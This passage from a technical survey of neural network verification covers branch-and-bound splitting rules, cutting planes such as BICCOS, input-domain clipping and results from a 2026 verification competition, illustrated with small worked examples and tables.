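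The running example shows the possible gain. The inequality y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0 relates the two neurons, and with a multiplier of 1 the Lagrangian is

y₁ − y₂ + 1/4 + (y₂ − y₁) = 1/4.

The root alone then proves the property. Under the cost model, MN-BaB's node can take up to seven times as long as an ordinary one before the seven-node tree becomes faster. If the ordinary verifier also recomputes the range of z₂, that limit falls to three times as long.

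Finding the inequalities also takes time. An inequality that holds for the whole input set also holds in every subproblem, so a verifier can generate it once at the root and reuse it throughout the search. This is worthwhile when the tree is large, but may not be when a property needs only a few splits. Each additional multiplier still slows every step a little and uses memory that could hold more subproblems.

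The comparison between PRIMA and β-CROWN does not show whether MN-BaB is right to favor tighter bounds over more subproblems, because PRIMA did not split the problem into subproblems. Current practice suggests that combining the two approaches works well. α,β-CROWN began with subproblems that each took little compute to bound, and later added cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation during the search.

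### The 2026 competition

The latest large comparison is the 2026 verification competition, which ran all tools on cloud machines of equal price. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions.

| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Questions solved |
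|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the questions, as well as all 245 in a smaller second track. Vibecheck came close behind it. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created this tool in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It combines optimised slopes, zonotopes and integer programming with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. Ladner and colleagues conclude that, as in the previous year, the best tools combine bound propagation on graphics processors with branch-and-bound.

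The benefit of the search varies greatly between benchmarks. On small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, SuperSimple proved 54 properties without splitting, and α,β-CROWN proved 139. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, SuperSimple proved 161 and α,β-CROWN proved 418. These networks have at most 13,000 parameters, so SuperSimple's lack of a graphics processor is unlikely to explain the difference. On a malware-detection benchmark, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121.

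The questions that α,β-CROWN did not solve are concentrated in a few kinds of network. The next table lists these networks with the average time limit per question. The counts of unsolved questions can include errors and "unknown" answers as well as timeouts.

| Networks | Questions | Time limit (s) | Unsolved, α,β-CROWN | Unsolved, Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 200 | 100 | 77 | 89 |
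| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 200 | 100 | 40 | 42 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 180 | 30 | 28 | 28 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 200 | 100 | 23 | 22 |
| Convolutional networks trained for certification | 60 | 360 | 22 | 27 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with sign activations | 45 | 480 | 9 | 23 |
| YOLO object detector | 72 | 300 | 6 | 8 |
| The other 17 benchmarks | 2,416 | varies | 4 | 26 |

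All but 4 of the 209 questions that α,β-CROWN left unsolved concern these seven groups of image networks. Most have thousands of inputs, which makes splitting the input range impractical. The number of parameters does not reliably predict difficulty. The vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, while α,β-CROWN solved all 18 questions about VGGNet16, which has 138 million.

The softmax layers in transformers probably contribute to the difficulty. Unlike a ReLU, a softmax function stays curved no matter how often the verifier splits its range, so splitting can shrink the relaxation gap but not close it.

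ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions. The organisers penalise a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample, and no tool found one for this benchmark. The results therefore do not confirm the 77 proofs that ACT reported and α,β-CROWN did not. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

Time limits also matter, because the fully connected classifiers come from a benchmark that tests speed and allows an average of only 30 seconds per question. The traffic-sign benchmark is harder to interpret because no tool proved any of its properties. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, and the other nine properties may be false too.

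The networks trained for certification caused timeouts even in the earlier test with a 1,000-second limit. About 70% of those timeouts came from the two CIFAR-10 networks for perturbations of 2/255, and only 9% from the two for 8/255. However, the 8/255 networks correctly classify only about 57% of unaltered images, compared with about 84% for the 2/255 networks.

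## Choosing splits and adding cuts

The choice of splits can affect the size of a search tree as much as the quality of the bounds can. In f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 1/4, splitting the first neuron leads to seven nodes if the verifier keeps the range [−1, 1] for the second neuron's input z₂. If it splits the second neuron instead and keeps the old range for z₁, the search ends after three nodes. For z₂ ≥ 0, the second neuron's output y₂ is x, and the first neuron's triangle still requires y₁ ≥ x, so f is at least 1/4. For z₂ ≤ 0, y₂ is 0 and y₁ is at least 0, so f is again at least 1/4.

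A verifier therefore needs a quick way to tell which split is better before making it. It can also use what it has proved in one branch to add constraints that tighten the bounds in other branches.

### Estimating the effect of a split

The most reliable way to choose a split is to compute bounds for both children of every possible split and pick the best one. Specialists in integer programming call this full strong branching. On the CIFAR-10 network with 6,244 ReLUs, a single choice could require 12,488 bounds, of which the search would use only two. De Palma and colleagues consider this impractical.

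One backward pass of bound propagation provides a rough estimate for every neuron at once. Take an unstable neuron with input range [l, u], and let −λ be the coefficient of its output y in the current lower bound on f. If λ is positive, the pass replaces y with the upper line of the neuron's triangle, and λ is the multiplier on that line. Each unit by which the line exceeds the true output lowers the bound by λ. The line is farthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the distance is −ul/(u − l). The relaxation of this neuron therefore lowers the bound by at most

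t = λ · (−ul)/(u − l).

A split makes the neuron linear and removes this loss, so t can serve as a simple score. If λ is negative, the bound does not use the upper line and t is 0. In the running example, the largest distance is 1/2 for both neurons, and λ is −1 for the first and 1 for the second. The scores are therefore 0 and 1/2, which correctly rank the second neuron higher.

A finer estimate treats the two children separately. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, derive it from the dual objective by comparing the neuron's own terms before and after the split. Let b be the neuron's bias, the constant part of its input, and let r = u/(u − l) be the slope of the upper line. With Wong and Kolter's slopes, the estimated gains are

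t − (1 − r)λb for the child with z ≥ 0,

t + rλb for the child with z ≤ 0.

Their average, with weights r and 1 − r, is t, so the bias only shifts some of the gain from one child to the other.

BaBSR's splitting rule, SR, combines these estimates into one score per neuron and uses t instead if the best score is below a threshold. The estimates don't account for how a split changes the multipliers in earlier layers.

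### Filtered Smart Branching

De Palma and colleagues use the scores only to draw up a shortlist. Their rule, Filtered Smart Branching (FSB), works as follows:

1. In each layer, take the neuron with the best estimated gain and the neuron with the highest t. FSB modifies SR's gain score to favour splits that help both children instead of just one.
2. Bound both children of each candidate, using the better of CROWN and Wong and Kolter's method.
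3. Choose the candidate whose weaker child has the highest bound.

The deep CIFAR-10 network has five hidden layers, so FSB considers at most ten candidate splits, which produce 20 children. Bounding each child with two methods takes about 40 backward passes in total. Bounding the two chosen children with 100 proximal steps then takes at least 400 forward and backward passes. De Palma and colleagues found that choosing splits took negligible time.

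In the running example, these quick bounds are −3/4 for both children of the first neuron, and 1/4 and −1/4 for the children of the second. The −1/4 is too low because the quick methods neither optimise the slopes nor use the split constraint, but they still rank the two neurons correctly.

To measure the effect of the splitting rule alone, De Palma and colleagues computed all bounds with the proximal solver. The table gives average times in seconds, with the average number of subproblems and the share of runs that timed out in brackets. A timeout counts as one hour.

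| Splitting rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR | 823 (146,700; 20%) | 524 (67,496; 11%) | 234 (15,443; 4%) |
| SR with FSB's modified score | 704 (125,989; 17%) | 300 (38,477; 6%) | 256 (13,573; 4%) |
| Graph neural network | 634 (92,904; 14%) | 275 (25,337; 6%) | 88 (3,959; 1%) |
| FSB | 546 (85,434; 12%) | 247 (20,324; 6%) | 32 (1,702; 0%) |

(SR's times differ slightly from those in the earlier comparison of bounding methods, because the verifier here also computed upper bounds to detect empty subproblems.)

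FSB was the fastest rule on all three networks. On the deep network, it reduced the number of subproblems to a ninth and the time to a seventh. Much of the time saved came from four difficult properties on which SR timed out. These timeouts contributed 144 seconds to SR's average of 234 seconds, and FSB solved all four properties within the hour.

On the deep network, the modified score alone reduced the number of subproblems but made the search slower. This was because it tended to choose neurons in earlier layers, and BaBSR recomputes the intermediate bounds of every layer after a split.

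The graph neural network is a learned rule by Jingyue Lu and Pawan Kumar. It takes the structure of the network being verified as input and imitates strong branching. The verifier uses SR instead when the rule's choice looks poor. De Palma and colleagues retrained the graph neural network with their own solver for this test, but FSB did better without any training.

### Looking two splits ahead

A split that looks good by itself may leave two subproblems that are hard to split further. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore simulates several splits in a row. For each shortlisted neuron, the method tries both phases, uses a simpler rule to choose the next neuron in each subproblem, and tries both phases of that neuron too. It scores the resulting subproblems, combines the scores and restores the original state before making the real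 split. FSB is the special case with one simulated split.

With 15 candidates and a depth of two, lookahead must bound 30 children and 60 grandchildren to choose one split. Davis and colleagues use it only for the first five levels or rounds of the search, where a bad split affects the most subproblems, and then switch to a simpler rule.

In Marabou, the score depends on how many other neurons the simulated split makes stable. If it stabilises a neurons in one child and b in the other, the score is

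ab/(a + b + 1).

This rewards balance. A split that stabilises five neurons on each side scores 2.3, while one that stabilises nine and one scores 0.8.

The verifier can also use the simulations to prove facts that remain useful whichever split it makes. If a neuron's input is non-negative in both children, it is also non-negative in the parent, so the verifier never has to split that neuron there. Davis and colleagues use this deduction in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, where they consider it unsound because tighter ranges can lead CROWN to looser bounds. But a looser bound is still valid, so it should only make the deduction weaker, not unsound.

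They tested lookahead in Marabou with two existing rules, BaBSR's rule and pseudo-impact. Pseudo-impact tracks how much past splits on each neuron have helped. The table shows how many questions each version solved within 30 minutes.

| Benchmark | Questions | BaBSR | BaBSR, lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact, lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patterns (NAP) | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
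| Computer systems (NN4Sys) | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST, four networks | 2,000 | 1,082 | 1,101 | 1,073 | 1,083 |
| Total | 2,355 | 1,192 | 1,228 | 1,174 | 1,201 |

The largest gain, 57% more solved questions, came from BaBSR on NAP, but the totals rose by only 2% to 3%. The NAP result is also sensitive to the depth setting. Changing it from five to four or six reduced the number of solved questions from 47 to 36.

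Lookahead takes more time than it saves on easy questions. One NAP question took 0.22 seconds without lookahead and 2.48 seconds with it. On a hard NN4Sys question, lookahead took 7 seconds but reduced the total time from 538 seconds to 66.

In α,β-CROWN, lookahead's gain over FSB was smaller but more consistent. On questions that needed branch-and-bound, lookahead cut average times by 8% to 22% on six groups of image networks and raised the number solved from 411 to 413. Using it for only the first round gave most of this improvement, which suggests that the first split matters most.

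### Learning from earlier searches

A verifier that runs many queries on the same network can learn which splits tend to work well. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) trains an agent to choose splits by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the agent's choices according to rewards and penalties. For each neuron, the agent receives the neuron's bounds and its scores under existing splitting rules. It also receives the search depth and the number of neurons without a fixed phase. It then chooses which neuron to split and which phase to explore first.

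A fixed penalty for every split did not guide the agent well. Swisa and Katz instead wait until the verifier has finished the part of the tree below a split and set the penalty to

(number of splits made there) / (2ᵏ − 1),

where k is the number of neurons that still lacked a fixed phase. A split that lets the verifier close its branches early costs almost nothing, while one that leads to a full search costs 1. The agent first imitates existing rules and then experiments with its own choices.

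They tested it in Marabou on the networks for aircraft collision avoidance, after training one agent for safety properties and another for local robustness. Every rule in the comparison used pseudo-impact for the first three splits. Polarity, one of the fixed rules, gives priority to neurons whose input range is balanced around zero. The table gives the number of questions solved and the average time, with each timeout counted as one hour.

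| Rule | Safety, solved of 170 | Time (s) | Robustness, solved of 2,970 | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 147 | 693 | 2,848 | 328 |
| Polarity | 143 | 771 | 2,826 | 349 |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 | 2,794 | 377 |
| Pseudo-impact | 107 | 1,347 | 2,407 | 750 |

The learned rule was 10% faster than the best fixed rule on safety properties and 6% faster on robustness. Swisa and Katz's abstract also mentions a substantial reduction in solver iterations, but the learned rule needed about 5% more iterations than polarity in both tests.

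Training took about two hours per agent. The agent saves about 79 seconds per safety question and 21 seconds per robustness question compared with polarity, so it recovers the training time after roughly 90 safety questions or 350 robustness questions. Training an agent makes little sense for a network that will be verified only a few times. The experiment does not show whether an agent trained on one architecture would help with another.

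### Splitting the difference between two runs

Some properties compare two runs of a network. Global robustness, for example, requires that whenever two inputs in a region differ by at most ε, their outputs differ by at most δ. A verifier can treat this as one problem with two copies of the network, which makes a new kind of split possible.

Fukuda and colleagues split on the sign of Δz, the difference between a neuron's inputs in the two copies. If Δz is at least zero, the difference between the neuron's outputs lies between 0 and Δz. Before the split, the relaxation has to cover both signs and includes combinations that neither sign allows. Their tool, SABRE, estimates the effect of each split from the corresponding terms of the dual objective, as BaBSR does for ordinary splits. The verifier has already computed these terms, so the estimate takes constant work per candidate.

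The next table shows how many of 817 problems three versions of the search solved, beyond the 115 that needed no splits.

| Benchmark | Ordinary splits, chosen from the dual | Difference splits, chosen at random | Difference splits, chosen from the dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 9 | 44 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 27 | 44 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 8 | 11 | 27 |
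| CIFAR-10 | 31 | 8 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 23 | 9 | 33 |
| Total | 98 | 116 | 204 |

On the first three benchmarks, even random splits on differences solved more problems than carefully chosen ordinary splits. Using the dual to choose the splits on differences improved the result on every benchmark.

Ordinary splits were better on CIFAR-10, mainly when the two inputs had to be very close. For ε = 1/256, ordinary splits solved 16 problems and SABRE solved 5, but for ε = 3/256 they solved 4 and SABRE solved 8. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that when the inputs are close, there is little uncertainty about the differences for SABRE's splits to remove, especially in a network with many unstable neurons. SABRE is also incomplete, because knowing the sign of Δz does not make either copy of the neuron linear.

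### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that removes points from the relaxation without removing any that the network can produce. For the earlier network h(x) = 5/2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1], the triangle relaxation gives −1/2 instead of the true minimum, 1/2. The inequality y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 holds for every real input, so it is a cut. With a multiplier of 1, the Lagrangian becomes

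5/2 − y₁ − y₂ + (y₁ + y₂ − 2) = 1/2,

which is the exact minimum.

GCP-CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2022, adds arbitrary cuts to bound propagation in this way. Each cut has one non-negative multiplier, which changes the coefficients in the backward pass. Gradient ascent adjusts these multipliers together with the slopes, so the verifier can use the cuts without a linear-programming solver.

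GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from a commercial solver. A cut can involve ReLU inputs, outputs and phase variables p (1 for on, 0 for off). If every p must be exactly 0 or 1, the constraints describe the network exactly and form a mixed-integer program. The solver generates cuts while trying to solve this program, and GCP-CROWN applies them on a graphics processor.

This works well for small networks, but the integer program grows with the network, and the solver may run out of time before it returns any cuts. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks of the 2024 competition, the solver returned an average of zero cuts before time ran out.

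### Cuts from subproblems already proved

Zhou and colleagues' method, BICCOS, obtains cuts from the search itself. When the verifier closes a subproblem, it has proved that one combination of phases contains no counterexample. Let P be the set of neurons that this subproblem switches on and N the set it switches off. The inequality

Σ_{i in P} pᵢ − Σ_{i in N} pᵢ ≤ |P| − 1

excludes that combination and no other.

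Suppose the verifier has closed the subproblem of h in which both ReLUs are on, where y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁ and h is at least 1/2. It then infers the cut p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1. Each ReLU input has the range [−2, 2], so the relaxation has the constraint yᵢ ≤ 2pᵢ. With the cut, this gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2, which raises the bound at the root from −1/2 to 1/2.

Unlike an ordinary cut, this one removes inputs that the network can receive, such as (1, 0), which switches both ReLUs on. This is safe only because the verifier has already proved the property for those inputs. The new bound applies to the remaining inputs.

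But the cut would not help in the tree that produced it, because every other branch differs from the closed one in the phase of at least one split neuron and so already satisfies the inequality. BICCOS deals with this in two ways.

BICCOS first tries to strengthen each cut by removing neurons from it. If switching on neuron A is enough to prove a subproblem that also fixes neuron B, the cut becomes p_A ≤ 0, which helps in branches where the original did not. BICCOS uses the split multipliers to choose which neurons to remove. It keeps splits with positive multipliers because their constraints contribute to the bound. Among splits with a multiplier of zero, it drops the half that improved the bound least during the search. A zero multiplier does not prove that a split is unnecessary, so BICCOS recomputes the bound without the dropped splits and accepts the stronger cut only if the proof still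 succeeds.

BICCOS can also grow several shallow trees with different splits before the main search. A cut from one tree can tighten the bounds in another, and the verifier then continues with the most promising tree. It explores subproblems near the root first, because these have the fewest splits and give the strongest cuts.

Solvers for logical formulas derive constraints from contradictions in a similar way, but they use these constraints only to rule out combinations of phases. A cut can also improve the bound of a subproblem in which none of the cut's neurons have been split yet.

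### When cuts save time

Zhou and colleagues compared BICCOS with β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN on the same hardware and with the same splitting rule, FSB. The table gives the percentage of questions verified and the average time in seconds. The first three networks are the ones Wang and colleagues used to test β-CROWN without a full search, and oval22 is a competition benchmark with 30 questions.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Upper limit |
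|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 71.0 (3.5) | 70.5 (7.3) | 75.5 (13.4) | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, about 10,000 activations | 42.5 (4.8) | 47.5 (9.7) | 48.5 (10.3) | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, about 20,000 activations | 47.5 (6.4) | 49.0 (10.1) | 54.5 (17.8) | 65.0 |
| oval22 | 66.7 (23.3) | 83.3 (32.1) | 86.7 (59.8) | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 2024 | 59.5 (15.5) | 59.5 (19.3) | 62.5 (13.6) | 84.0 |
| TinyImageNet, 2024 | 67.5 (28.9) | 67.0 (31.6) | 70.0 (16.3) | 78.5 |

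BICCOS verified the most questions on every benchmark. Its average time was often higher, which Zhou and colleagues attribute partly to the harder questions that only it solved. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, BICCOS reduced the share of undecided images from 17.5% to 10.5%.

BICCOS can also use the integer-programming solver's cuts, and on oval22 these matter more than the cuts it infers. With inferred cuts alone, it verified 73.3% of the questions, fewer than GCP-CROWN.

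On the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, calling the integer-programming solver added about three to four seconds to the average time and produced no cuts. On the small MNIST network, a basic version of BICCOS without the solver's cuts or the extra trees reached the upper limit of 76.5% in 5.6 seconds on average. The default version took more than twice as long and verified slightly less.

Growing several trees takes 2 to 10 seconds, and strengthening the cuts takes 3 to 20 seconds in total on hard properties. This extra time isn't worthwhile when ordinary branch-and-bound can prove the property in a second, or when the time limit is short. On hard properties, these steps can save far more time than they take. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, β-CROWN needed an average of 63,810 subproblems per verified property. BICCOS reduced this to 18,614 with about 170 inferred cuts,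 and to 9,903 when it also used the solver's cuts.

### Shrinking the input domain

Linear constraints can also shrink the input box. Clip-and-Verify, which Duo Zhou, Jorge Chavez and colleagues published in 2025, uses them to clip the domains of subproblems.

The principle is easy to see on the network h. At the root, the two upper lines add up to x₁ + 2, so bound propagation gives

h(x) ≥ 1/2 − x₁.

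A counterexample needs h(x) ≤ 0, so it can exist only where x₁ ≥ 1/2, and the verifier can discard the rest of the box. With x₁ in [1/2, 1], the range of each ReLU input shrinks from [−2, 2] to [−1/2, 2], and the upper lines add up to 1.6x₁ + 0.8. Their sum is at most 2.4, so h is at least 0.1 on the remaining box, which proves the property without a split or a cut.

Split constraints can clip the box in the same way. In the running example, requiring z₁ ≥ 0 clips the box to [0, 1], and recomputing the range of z₂ on this box leads to the three-node tree.

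For a box with many inputs, clipping one coordinate at a time takes a single pass. Suppose every counterexample must satisfy a·x + c ≤ 0, and let m < 0 be the smallest value of a·x + c on the box. Moving xᵢ a distance d away from its best end raises this value by |aᵢ|d, so a counterexample can have xᵢ at most

−m/|aᵢ|

from that end. The constraint shortens the range of xᵢ only if this distance is less than the range's width. In h, m is −1/2 and |a₁| is 1, so x₁ can be at most 1/2 away from 1.

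Clipping helps most on problems with few inputs. In an image classifier with thousands of pixels, each pixel usually has only a small effect on the bound, so one constraint clips the box noticeably only when the bound is already close to zero. Clipping improves the triangles only if the verifier recomputes the intermediate bounds, which BaDNB avoids doing to save time.
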